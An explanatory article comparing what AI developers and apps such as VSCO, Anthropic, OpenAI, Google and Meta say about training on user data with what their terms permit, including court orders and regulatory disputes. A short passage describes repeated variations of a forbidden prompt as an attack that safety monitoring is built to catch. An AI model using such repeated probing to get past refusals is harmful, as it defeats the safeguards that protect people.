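# What AI developers say they do and what their terms allow them to do

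## How does describing a practice differ from promising to keep it?

AI developers explain on help pages what happens to users' data, list in their terms of service what they may do with it, and describe in safety policies how they test their most capable models. Some also sign pledges to governments or write a public purpose into their corporate charters. Much of this material only describes what a company does at the time of writing, though customers, journalists and officials often read all of it as promises. The legal terms allow the company to do more than it describes, or to change what it does.

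A *statement of practice* describes what a company does now without promising that it will continue. A *commitment* is a statement that the company will or will not do something in future, whether or not a court could enforce it. A *reserved right* is something a company's terms allow it to do, whether or not it does so now. A company can describe one practice and reserve the right to another without contradicting itself. For example, it can truthfully tell customers that it doesn't train AI on their photos while holding a licence that would let it start doing so.

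### What each wording rules out

Suppose a photo-sharing company could train an AI model on its users' pictures. It can write about this in several common ways, which differ in what a user can count on a year later.

| Wording | Kind of statement | What it rules out next year |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not train on your photos" | Statement of practice | Nothing. The company can start next year without having written anything false. |
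| "We do not intend to train on your photos" | Statement of present intention | Nothing. The sentence is false only if the company already plans to train. |
| "We will not train on your photos" | Commitment | Training on the photos, while the commitment stands. |
| "We will not train on your photos unless you agree" | Commitment with an exception | Training on the photos of anyone who has not agreed. |
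| "We may train on your photos" | Reserved right | Nothing. The company can start, stop or never begin. |

"We do not" describes a company's current practice. Outsiders can sometimes check the statement against what the company does, and a company that publishes a false statement may break consumer law. But the statement does not commit the company to the same practice next year. "We do not intend to" covers the future but gives readers less assurance, because outsiders cannot inspect a company's intentions, and even an honest company may change them.

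The value of a promise not to do something depends on its scope. In November 2026 the online marketplace Etsy added a clause on AI training to its terms, and sellers protested. Etsy then clarified that it will not use their content to train AI that can copy their work (Moon, 2026, *Etsy says it will not use sellers' content to train AI*). That commitment covers only one kind of AI, and seems to leave out, for example, a model that ranks search results.

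When a company says it "will not" do something "unless" an exception applies, the reader needs to know who controls the exception. Under OpenAI's agreement with business customers, the company will not use their content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees, so the customer decides. Other exceptions depend on events that the customer cannot influence. An *escape clause* releases a company from a commitment in stated circumstances, such as a competitor's conduct. A *conditional commitment* applies only if a stated event occurs or others act in the same way, as when a developer promises to pause its work if its rivals pause too.

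Under OpenAI's consumer terms, the company "may" use content "to provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services". This wording gives OpenAI permission but doesn't specify how far the company uses it. Someone who had read only OpenAI's business agreement would have quite the wrong idea of a consumer's position.

### Which text counts

Such differences arise partly because different people write a company's documents for different readers. Communications staff write a blog post to announce something, and may never revise it when the product changes. Support staff write help pages that explain how the product works this month. Lawyers write the privacy policy, which data-protection law requires in many places, and the contract with the user, usually called the terms of service or terms of use.

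AI developers often have other documents. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on testing for and managing severe risks from its most capable models. A *voluntary pledge* is a public promise, often made to a government, that no law or contract required. A *corporate charter* sets up the company. A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that the directors must balance against shareholders' interests.

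A page titled as a list of commitments may also contain descriptions of current practice. *Commitments to creators*, a promotional page by Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, has several entries in the present tense. Adobe says there that it prohibits third parties from training on the customer content it hosts, and refers readers to its terms of use for the prohibition. A reader who wants to know what Adobe has bound itself to do must read those terms.

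The *governing text* is the document that prevails when a company's statements conflict. It is usually a contract or charter, and many contracts contain a clause that ranks them against related documents. Adobe's product-specific terms prevail over its general terms where the two conflict. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, likewise prevail where they conflict with a user's other agreement. This includes the business agreement, so a business customer who relies on its clause about training should also read the *Service terms* for the product.

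The *amendment clause* says who may change a document, by what procedure and with what notice. It determines how long a reader can rely on what the governing text says today. Customers with bargaining power can get a strict clause, but ordinary users rarely do. In an agreement for US government buyers, OpenAI accepted that material updates to its policies would apply only if the customer affirmatively agreed, although starting to use a new service counted as agreement.

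Documents also differ in who can enforce them. *Standing* is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. A user who has accepted a contract can normally bring a claim under it, but a member of the public who has only read a company's charter or safety framework usually lacks standing.

### VSCO's change of terms

VSCO, a San Francisco company with a photo editing and sharing app, has used most of these wordings within about two years. In mid-2024 users objected to a new licence that gave the company wide rights over their pictures. The description of the licence quoted in iMore's *VSCO updates Terms of Use to include a "non-exclusive worldwide license"* did not include the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable". VSCO's *Terms of Use* (2025), in force from March of that year, included both, as well as a right "to develop, train, and improve AI or machine learning models". Users had to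 go to a help page for the details.

On that page, VSCO's *Creator Content Standards*, the company treated paid and free users differently. It would not use paid members' work to develop, train or improve generative AI, but it might use the public photos of free accounts for that purpose, either in its own models or in those of partners. The commitment to paid members was conditional on an active membership. Once a membership lapsed, VSCO would treat the member's content like that of a free account, including public photos posted while the member was paying.

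The permission drew wide notice only in May 2026, when the photographer Simon Migaj read the terms and objected. VSCO's chief executive, Eric Wittman, answered in PetaPixel's *VSCO Terms of Use Explained* (2026) that the company does not use paying subscribers' content for AI training, "Full stop", but may use free members' public photos. A free member could avoid this by paying or by no longer posting publicly.

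In November VSCO changed its terms again. The company now states that it does not and will not use users' photos to train generative AI or machine learning models, according to gen-ai.news' *VSCO Updates Its Policy to Explicitly State It Won't Train AI* (2026), a summary of a PetaPixel report.

The "does not" in that sentence describes VSCO's practice in November. It doesn't cover what the company did with free members' photos in earlier months, or what became of any model already trained on them. The "will not" is a commitment about the future. For free members, this commitment replaces a right that VSCO had reserved. That is a larger change than the clarification of vague wording that gen-ai.news describes, since VSCO had stated the old permission openly on its help page. For paid members, it puts a promise from the help page into the contract.

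How much VSCO gave up depends on the wording of its November promise. In May, Wittman told PetaPixel that the app uses machine learning to suggest visually similar photos, and that VSCO develops this feature with licensed images, including those of free members. If the promise covers every machine learning model, VSCO needs another source of images for the feature. If "generative" limits the whole phrase, the company can keep using these images.

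Gen-ai.news also argues that a change to the terms carries more weight than a blog post because it creates a binding commitment. That is right for as long as the text stays in force. In the version of VSCO's *Terms of Use* that took effect on June 22, 2026, the amendment clause began "These Terms are subject to change at any time". Material changes took effect for existing users 30 days after VSCO posted or sent a notice, or sooner if they consented. Anyone who kept using the app accepted the change, and anyone who disagreed had to stop using it, close their account and cancel any subscription. If VSCO kept this clause in November, it can change "will not" back to "may" with a month's notice and without asking users to agree. VSCO followed the same timetable for the June version, which applied immediately to accounts opened from May 22, according to a notice on its 2025 terms.

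Leaving VSCO might not have ended every permission a user had given. Both versions of the terms listed provisions that continue after the agreement ends, and in June 2026 VSCO added "perpetual licenses" to the list. A promise not to train limits how the company uses its licence but does not by itself cancel it. Unless the November text also gave up the older permission, VSCO could drop the promise and argue that it still held training rights over photos uploaded under the earlier terms.

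The June terms limited what a user could recover if VSCO broke a promise that was still in effect. Most disputes went to individual arbitration, a private procedure that replaces court, unless the user had opted out in time. Users could still ask a court for an order against misuse of their copyright. The terms capped damages at $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater, so a free member could recover at most $100 in damages.

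The contract also limited what counted as a promise. Under an entire-agreement clause, the terms, their amendments and any additional agreements made up the whole agreement between VSCO and the user. VSCO's *Privacy Policy* supplements the terms and is subject to all their provisions. Wittman's "Full stop", in an interview with a photography website, was not part of that agreement. The help page's status was less clear, because VSCO expressly made its community guidelines and copyright policy part of the terms but mentioned the Creator Content Standards only as a further description of the training right.

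### Why companies reserve rights, and why outsiders object

Companies have ordinary reasons for writing terms that are broader than their practice, including legal caution. A service that shows one person's photo on another person's phone copies and displays a copyrighted work, which requires permission. Wittman told PetaPixel that VSCO could not legally render photos on different devices or let users share their profiles without a broad licence. The right to sublicense lets a service pass its permission on to outside suppliers whose technology it runs on. Adobe gave the same explanation after a dispute over its own terms in June 2024. Lawyers also have reason to prefer broad terms, because a company can break a narrow promise by accident but is not liable for leaving a permission unused.

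Uncertainty about future technology and products also discourages companies from making promises. VSCO's licence covers any technology "whether now known or developed in the future", and its general counsel, Sara Lee, explained part of the licence by saying the company wanted to be able to present content in new ways later. OpenAI's *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates* gives examples of why the company changes its terms, including legal or safety reasons, circumstances beyond its control, and adapting to or developing new technologies. A firm that had promised ten years ago never to let software analyse its users' pictures would now have trouble offering visual search.

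These reasons explain only part of the terms' breadth. A company needs a licence to display a photo, but the right to train AI on it is a separate permission. VSCO exempted paid members, so it could write a narrower permission when it wanted one. Other companies have narrowed their terms after customers noticed a clause and protested. In July 2025, the file-transfer service WeTransfer revised terms that might have allowed AI training (PetaPixel, *WeTransfer Changes Policy After Concern It Could Train AI on User's Photos*, 2025). Meta removed the word "train" from its forthcoming commercial terms in October 2026 (Pearl, *'We've Heard You'*, 2026). Because both companies were responding to complaints, these cases don't show how often companies narrow their terms unprompted.

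Outsiders object because they rely on the description and bear the consequences when the practice changes. A photographer who chooses an app for its stated practice may spend years building a portfolio and an audience there. If the practice changes, the company gains new training material, and the photographer has a month to accept the change or start again elsewhere. Closing the account later does not remove the pictures from what a model has already learned. None of this requires bad faith, and PetaPixel acknowledged that VSCO's broad wording need not mean anything nefarious, but it also pointed out how hard it is to predict what a company will do with images it has a licence to use. Wittman said, "What we can commit to is transparency about what we're actually doing". A company could keep that commitment by describing its practice accurately, even if it changed the practice completely.

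Many people who rely on a company's statements about its most capable AI systems never agreed to its terms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI. It includes the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments because Rost considers them the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems, though Rost also rates their institutional design the weakest of the six. These ratings are one analyst's, but if a developer loosens its safety framework, any added risk does fall partly on people who have no contract or account with it.

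## What do developers say about training on users' conversations, and what do their terms allow?

Chatbot developers commonly have the right over conversations that VSCO gave up over photos. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that the developers of most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. A developer that trains on a conversation uses its text as an example for a later model, which may learn how people phrase requests, how a programming problem was solved and sometimes facts about the person. Users can usually switch this off, but the privacy policy determines how much the switch covers, and the help page for the switch doesn't always match the policy.

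### The consumer terms

Anthropic's current clause on training took effect on July 8, 2026, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, has recorded its text. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) explains the training setting to users of its chatbot, Claude. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) are the equivalent documents for ChatGPT. Google (2026) describes the settings for its Gemini chatbot in a "privacy hub". Google (2025) gave the retention periods in an earlier version of its Gemini terms, and Terms.Law (2026), an automated review of such terms, listed the same periods in June 2026.

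| | Claude Free, Pro and Max | ChatGPT for individuals | Gemini apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Anthropic may train unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train unless the user opts out | Google trains while "Keep Activity" is on, as it is by default |
| How to opt out | Privacy settings, or an incognito chat | Data controls or the privacy portal, or a temporary chat | Turn off Keep Activity |
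| Retention | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off, up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| What the company may still use after an opt-out | Conversations flagged for safety review, and those the user rates or reports | Whole conversations that the user rates | Chats sent as feedback, and anonymised data drawn from chats |
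| Date of text | Policy: July 8, 2026. Help page: March 16, 2026. Retention: August 2025 | Policy: September 10, 2026. Help page: March 13, 2026 | Hub: May 5, 2026. Retention: March 2025 and March 2026 |

The dates matter because companies often revise these texts. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists another change to Anthropic's policy, on September 12, that added 11 sentences and modified two.

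Meta and xAI also leave it to users to opt out. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Meta AI and xAI's Grok among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. In July 2024, the social network X introduced a setting, on by default, that let Grok learn from users' posts and their chats with it. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on European adults' conversations with Meta AI, and offered a form for objecting.

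### Where the help pages and the policies part

Anthropic's help page and privacy policy differ most over connected services. Claude can fetch files from a user's Google Drive or messages from another app. According to the help page, the conversations Anthropic may train on exclude "raw content from connectors" unless the user copies it into the chat. Under the July 2026 privacy policy, however, data Claude retrieves from a third-party service "becomes part of your Inputs", and the training clause covers inputs with no exception for connectors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trains on the raw files, but the clause as written would seem to allow it. If Anthropic decided to do so, it would mainly have to correct its help page.

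The two texts also describe the default in opposite terms. Anthropic says on the help page that it uses conversations if "you choose to allow us", but says in the policy that it may use them "unless you opt out". Both descriptions are accurate for someone who thought about the setting and left it on, but only the policy's wording fairly describes what happened if someone clicked past it.

A Claude user's opt-out from training doesn't cover conversations that Anthropic flags for safety review. According to its help page, Anthropic uses these conversations to detect breaches of its rules and enforce the rules, including by training models for its safeguards team. Its policy also allows their use to "advance AI safety research", which could cover much more than a filter for harmful requests. Users have some reason to accept this exception, since without it someone planning an attack could stop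 their own chats from being used to improve detection. But users can't tell in advance which conversations Anthropic's systems will flag.

OpenAI's help page exists in at least two versions. The one dated March 2026 says OpenAI's models improve "when you share your content with us". Another, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, says "when you allow your content to be used", although under both versions users must opt out of training. The second version also says that a thumbs up or thumbs down makes the entire conversation available for training, even after an opt-out. The March version doesn't mention this. Someone who has opted out and then rates a bad answer may be allowing OpenAI to train on the medical or legal question that led to it.

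Even a careful user could miss some of OpenAI's separate training controls. Codex, its coding agent, has its own control for training on full environments (the files and tools the agent works with), and neither the ChatGPT setting nor the privacy portal changes it. Opting out applies only to new conversations. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account for use in improving its models. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, but if a user saves one, OpenAI treats it like any other conversation.

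Google is more explicit about what its setting doesn't cover. ConductAtlas quotes a clause saying that when Keep Activity is off, future chats "won't be used to train our AI models" unless the user sends feedback. But Google says the activity settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. It may also still use human reviewers to help protect itself and its users when the setting is off. Google keeps chats that reviewers have already seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals, because they are stored separately and disconnected from the user's account.

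### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic promised users stronger protection than an opt-out. In its June 2024 privacy policy, it said it would "not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models, unless" it had flagged the conversation for safety review, the user had reported the conversation to the company, or the user had explicitly opted in. Anthropic removed deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. It kept some material longer, up to two years for inputs flagged as violating its rules, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Aggregoctt's *Anthropic users face a new choice*.

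On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced new terms for Claude Free, Pro and Max, including the coding tool Claude Code when used through those accounts. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used". The old policy already let users opt in, and the new terms changed the default. Wheeler (2025) classified the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online terms.

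New users chose during sign-up whether Anthropic could train on their chats. Existing users saw a pop-up window with a heading about an update to the terms. According to TechCrunch, it had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below, a switch for training that Anthropic had already set to "On". Anyone who pressed the button without moving the switch agreed to training, and Anthropic could start using their new chats immediately. Users could postpone the decision until September 28, a deadline Anthropic later extended to October 8. After that, they had to make a choice before they could keep using Claude.

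Retention went from 30 days to five years for people who left the switch on and stayed at 30 days for those who declined. Anthropic said the longer period would support model development and safety work, such as systems that detect scams and abuse. The company would not use deleted conversations for future training. After a user accepted the new terms, they applied only to chats and coding sessions that the user then started or resumed, including old ones.

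Anthropic's procedure was fairer than VSCO's terms, which treated continued use as acceptance. Every continuing user had to go through a screen that offered the choice, old chats stayed out unless the user reopened them, and the same rules applied to free and paying users. The main weakness was that the switch was preset to "On". People tend to leave defaults alone, particularly when they want to get back to work, so the number who agreed would be a poor measure of how many wanted to take part. A switch preset to "Off", or two equal buttons, would have given Anthropic less data but better evidence of consent.

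In contract terms, Anthropic replaced a commitment with a reserved right. This didn't break the 2024 promise, which applied while that policy was in force (the law also limits some retroactive changes). But anyone who expected "we will not" to remain true of Claude was wrong after little more than a year. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) includes the sentence "While our products have evolved, our commitments haven't" in its summary of the July 2026 version. It lists three commitments, all in the present tense: Anthropic doesn't sell users' data, Claude remains free of ads, and users can control whether their conversations improve its models. The last was also true under the 2024 policy, when control meant that conversations weren't used this way unless the user asked.

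### Six developers' policies compared

Anthropic's change brought it into line with its competitors. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), a group led from Stanford University, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They built their coding scheme from the California Consumer Privacy Act, a state law on what companies must tell consumers about their data. They checked whether each company trained on chats, what personal data it collected and what choices it gave users.

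All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The chats could include uploaded files and sensitive details, such as health information. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats, as well as customer data from the company's other products. King and colleagues also found that the policies often left out essential information. Most of these findings are tentative because the study examined what the companies had written, not what entered their training data.

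The default has not changed in the year since, but the range of data around it mostly has. OpenAI now collects information about the ads that users of its Free and Go plans see and click on, and personalises those ads subject to their settings. Its policy also covers uploaded phone contacts and data from connected services. Anthropic's July 2026 policy added sections on tasks that Claude carries out in other apps and on checks of age or identity, which can involve an identity document or a facial image. These additions fill some of the gaps in disclosure that King and colleagues criticised. They also mean that a conversation can now include far more than what its user typed. Retention has changed less. OpenAI still keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, which many users will never do.

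### Why businesses get a promise

The August 2025 change didn't apply to Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or the API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their software. Under the commercial terms for those customers, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", a clause quoted by MPGone, a marketing blog. OpenAI makes its business customers a similar promise, but they can opt in to training, for example by sending feedback from OpenAI's testing page for developers. BAA Atlas' *Does Google Gemini train on your data?* (2026) reports that a data processing agreement for Google's Workspace products keeps customers' submissions out of models used outside their own organisation.

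Data-protection law is one reason the terms for business and consumer accounts differ. A business that puts its clients' records into an AI service is usually the "controller" of that data, meaning it decides what the data is for. The AI developer is a "processor", which may handle the data only on the controller's instructions. Anthropic's January 2026 policy used this distinction to explain why the consumer rules didn't apply to commercial accounts. A processor that trained its own models on the records for its own benefit would be acting outside its role, so business customers' lawyers ask for a contract that rules this out. Consumers don't have lawyers negotiating their terms, and the developer itself is the controller of their data.

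Bargaining power also matters. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality and a manufacturer has trade secrets, and either can take a large order to another supplier. An individual subscriber can also leave, but no developer will renegotiate its terms to keep one person. Price alone doesn't explain the difference between business and individual terms. Claude Max subscribers pay a good deal every month but get the same training default as free users, whereas VSCO exempted its paying members from training.

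Which terms apply depends on the account. A programmer who signs in to Claude Code with a personal Pro account is under the consumer terms, while a colleague who uses it through the company's API account is covered by the contractual promise not to train on their data. If the first programmer has left the training setting on, Anthropic may use their employer's code to train a future model.

A promise not to train on data doesn't limit how long the developer keeps it. Some businesses negotiate "zero data retention", under which the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI grants this to API customers only with its prior approval. In June 2026, Anthropic restricted it for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class and which include Claude Fable 5. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required customers with zero retention to accept 30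 days' storage if they wanted to use these models. Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt sent in the hope that one will work. Staff could read a conversation only if the system flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and a log recorded every access.

Anthropic did not change the arrangement for older models. But it reserved the right to designate future models with similar capabilities, so a customer who wanted the newest system would face the same condition each time. Businesses pushed for a different arrangement and largely got it. On September 1, after working with more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*,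 2026). Eligible customers would have zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23 enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored for safety purposes, had no comparable negotiation.

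### When a court overrides the description

OpenAI customers with zero retention benefited from it in 2025, when a court stopped the company from deleting chats. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other plaintiffs argued that ChatGPT's logs might contain evidence, such as answers reproducing their articles, and that OpenAI was destroying this evidence by deleting conversations. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to depart from its privacy practices, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

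The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without zero-retention agreements. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to API customers with zero-retention agreements, for whom OpenAI had no logs to keep. For everyone else, deleting a chat removed it from view, but a copy stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI told users that the order didn't change its training policies and that consumers still controlled whether their chats were used to improve ChatGPT. This answered concerns about training, but not the concerns of people who had deleted something private.

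OpenAI hadn't broken its own terms, because its description of deletion within 30 days made an exception for data it was "required to retain" for legal or security reasons. Here the exception covered the deleted chats of millions of people who had no part in the dispute, though most readers would take such a clause to cover a subpoena for one suspect's account. The current US policy has the same exception, with a subpoena as its example.

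OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved on October 9. The company returned to its usual deletion schedule, with exceptions for some accounts that the newspaper had identified. The agreement didn't require OpenAI to erase the logs it had already set aside, and the plaintiffs could still seek access to them. The plaintiffs were also seeking ordinary chats that OpenAI had kept. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

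## How far can a company change its terms on its own?

Most online contracts allow the company to change them, and a customer who disagrees can usually do little except leave. In October 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, was about to change its terms for business customers. The new terms would have given it rights over the content of their own websites, even if they had posted none of it on Meta's platforms. Publishers objected, courts in Norway and Brazil issued orders against the terms, and Meta put them on hold in early November. There was no final decision on whether the terms were lawful.

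### What Meta proposed

Meta's Commercial Terms apply to any business use of its products, even by a company that only manages a Facebook page or a WhatsApp channel and never buys an ad (Kubicki, 2026, *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*). Under the version due to start on October 30, Meta could send crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages, to any site "associated with your products or services". It could also crawl pages that became available through the activity of the business or of other users on Meta's products, according to the text quoted in *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

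The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for more than 2,000 US publishers, argued in *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) that the clause seemed to cover every article on a publisher's website, including those shared only by a reader. The clause also let Meta create "test credentials", which could mean registering its own accounts on a publisher's site. Meta declined to say whether it would use them to get past paywalls.

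A second clause allowed Meta to use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*). According to the News/Media Alliance, those products included everything Meta offers now or may offer later, such as the Meta AI chatbot and the Muse agent.

A business would accept the new terms by continuing to use its account. If it objected, it would have to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes". VSCO gave photographers much the same choice, but a photographer can post pictures on another app. *Meta backar* (Colliander, 2026) reported a warning from the head of Sweden's newspaper publishers' association that publishers could hardly refuse Meta without risking traffic, readers and subscription income.

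Publishers would also have had to cover Meta's costs if someone else sued over Meta's use of the content. Newspapers print many agency photographs that they have no right to license to others. If Meta had used one and the agency had sued, the newspaper could have had to pay.

Most of this was new. Kubicki found that the Commercial Terms in force since March 2024 had no crawling clause. Separate terms for advertisers, dated August 2025, let Meta crawl only the advertisers' own domains and URLs. In *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*, Southern (2026) also described the update as widening rights that advertisers had already granted.

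### Meta's account and the lawyers' reading

Nieman Lab, a journalism publication based at Harvard University, first reported the story on October 15, after asking three legal experts to review the terms. It reported that Meta could use the new wording to argue that it may scrape news sites and train AI on their content. The Associated Press quoted Meta's response in a story that the Free Speech Center republished as *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, wrote on October 16 that the company wanted accurate information about products sold on other websites to use in ads and recommendations, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites". Meta also said that it was not changing how it uses crawlers.

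On the same day, Meta removed "train" from the list of permitted uses and limited the others to "advertising and business products" (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). The edit had little legal effect. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, told Nieman Lab that the revised phrase was "still broad enough to drive a truck through". A company develops an AI model by training it, so the right to "develop" a product arguably includes the right to train a model. The terms also didn't define "advertising and business products", and Meta's business products include AI agents that deal with a company's customers.

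Meta told Nieman Lab that its edits had not broadened its existing rights and that website owners could use robots.txt, according to EconoTimes (2026) in *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes*. Robots.txt is a file in which a site asks crawlers to leave certain pages alone, but it doesn't block them. The legal experts thought the revised terms could supersede it, according to a passage of Nieman Lab's follow-up that Heer (2026) quoted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*. A publisher that had agreed by contract to let Meta crawl its site would be in a weak position to complain that Meta had ignored the file. The News/Media Alliance also pointed out that publishers who advertise generally have to admit Meta's ads crawler, and that the terms did not limit what Meta could do with the pages that crawler collected.

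Stone was mostly describing Meta's practice, while the lawyers were describing a right Meta had reserved. Meta's crawlers might have behaved the same way on October 31 as on October 29, but the update would have made a publisher that had never bought an ad grant a right it had not granted before. If Meta only wanted product listings, it could have limited the clause to prices and descriptions of goods for sale. The News/Media Alliance similarly argued that if Meta's public explanation was accurate, the company should have no objection to writing it into the terms.

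Maria Pallante, head of the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for the right in this clause, Meta was implicitly acknowledging that it needs permission to build products from creative works. But a cautious lawyer might ask for a licence even if the client believed it didn't need one, so the request proves little about Meta's legal position. The licence would still have been useful to Meta, which could have answered a copyright claim by pointing to the publisher's own agreement.

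### From a new date to a pause

On October 23 Meta moved the start date to November 20. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) said Meta did this after "active engagement" with the regulator. Publishers continued to press the company, and US senators Adam Schiff and Marsha Blackburn wrote to its chief executive asking Meta to withdraw the terms.

On October 28 Stone wrote that Meta did "not plan to make policy changes without a full consultation" with industry groups, and that the consultation might last beyond November 20. This stated only what Meta intended at the time, though Nieman Lab called it a pledge. A consultation would not have given publishers a veto. The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association considered Meta's assurances insufficient. It wanted the terms to commit Meta to respecting publishers' reservations against scraping, and it wanted any use of journalism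 in AI products to require a separate, voluntary and paid agreement. It also asked that publishers who refused to sign not lose visibility on Meta's platforms.

By then, ten media companies, including the public broadcaster NRK and the newspaper owner Schibsted, had asked the Oslo District Court for a temporary injunction, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Norwegian Media Groups Seek Court Order Pausing Meta Terms*. The court granted one on October 28. Its order, which ABC Nyheter (2026) quoted in *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten*, forbids Meta's Irish subsidiary from changing the Commercial Terms until a final ruling on whether the change is lawful. The judges thought the media companies could lose control of their content, according to Skipperø (2026) in *Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta*, and Meta had to pay 1.2 million kroner in legal costs. Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, who chairs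 the Norwegian association, said the court had agreed that Meta holds a dominant position and that the new terms are unreasonable. This is the winning side's summary, but it indicates that the case depended on competition law.

On November 3, a judge in São Paulo reached a similar result in a different way, in a case brought by three associations of Brazilian newspapers, broadcasters and magazines. *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (Gama, 2026), published by one of the associations, reports that Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem found signs of copyright infringement and contractual abuse. He stressed that anyone who reproduces or commercially exploits protected works needs the owners' permission. He suspended part of the terms and barred Meta from collecting or using content from the associations' members without authorisation, including for AI training. Meta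 also had to keep those members' accounts fully working if they refused the terms. It would be fined 1 million reais for each day of non-compliance, up to 100 million.

The contractual part of the Brazilian decision concerned a standard-form contract, which the customer can only accept or reject as a whole. Pires (2026) reported in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos* that the suspended clause required account holders to authorise the data collection to keep their accounts. The grounds Gama gives did not require the judge to find that Meta was dominant, so the same reasoning could apply to a smaller company. But the order protects only the associations' members, so it does not cover, for example, a Brazilian shop with an Instagram account. Both injunctions are provisional, and Meta could still win either case at trial.

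The CMA opened its investigation on October 30, and Meta said it welcomed the chance to explain its approach, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI*. On November 5 Meta took down the preview of the new terms and announced that the updates to four sets of terms would not take effect on November 20 and that the existing terms remained in force. The pause protects every business, including those that never sued, but only for as long as Meta chooses. Meta also keeps the right it has had since 2025 to crawl advertisers' websites.

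Several software companies had already gone through smaller versions of this dispute:

- In August 2023 users of the video-meeting service Zoom noticed that its terms appeared to allow AI training on their calls, and within days the company promised not to do it.
- In May 2024 customers of Slack, a workplace messaging service, found a policy that let it train machine-learning models on their data unless they opted out by email. Slack said it did not use the data for generative AI and reworded the policy.
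- In June 2024 Adobe asked users to accept terms that let it access their content by automated and manual means. After protests it added a contractual promise not to train generative AI on their work, apart from images they submitted to its stock library.

All three companies described practices more reassuring than their terms required, and publicity led each of them to narrow or clarify those terms. So far, Meta's customers have only had the old terms restored.

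### Notice and assent in American contract law

Without a regulator or a court order, a customer in the United States depends mainly on contract law, which requires both sides to agree to a change. The leading case on changes made without notice is *Douglas v. Talk America*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 2007. Joe Douglas had a long-distance telephone contract with a company that Talk America took over. Talk America posted a revised contract on its website that added charges, required disputes to go to arbitration and banned class actions. Douglas used the service for four more years without learning of the revision. The court held that he had not accepted it, because a revised contract is only an offer and nobody can accept an offer without knowing that it exists. The court also said that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

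Businesses can rely on this rule as well as consumers, but it wouldn't have helped the publishers much. They knew about Meta's terms, and their trade body, the News/Media Alliance, had written to Mark Zuckerberg about them, stating that its members did not consent and reserved all their rights. It is doubtful whether a customer can reject new terms and keep using the service. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), another federal appeals court held that Verio was bound by Register.com's conditions because it collected data from Register.com's computers every day and knew the conditions, even though it denied having agreed to them. The judges compared Verio to someone who takes apples from a roadside stand every day, knows the price and refuses to pay. Meta could have made the same argument against a publisher that kept its Facebook page. The publisher could have answered that it already had a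 contract, and that continuing to use Facebook under that contract didn't mean accepting the new terms.

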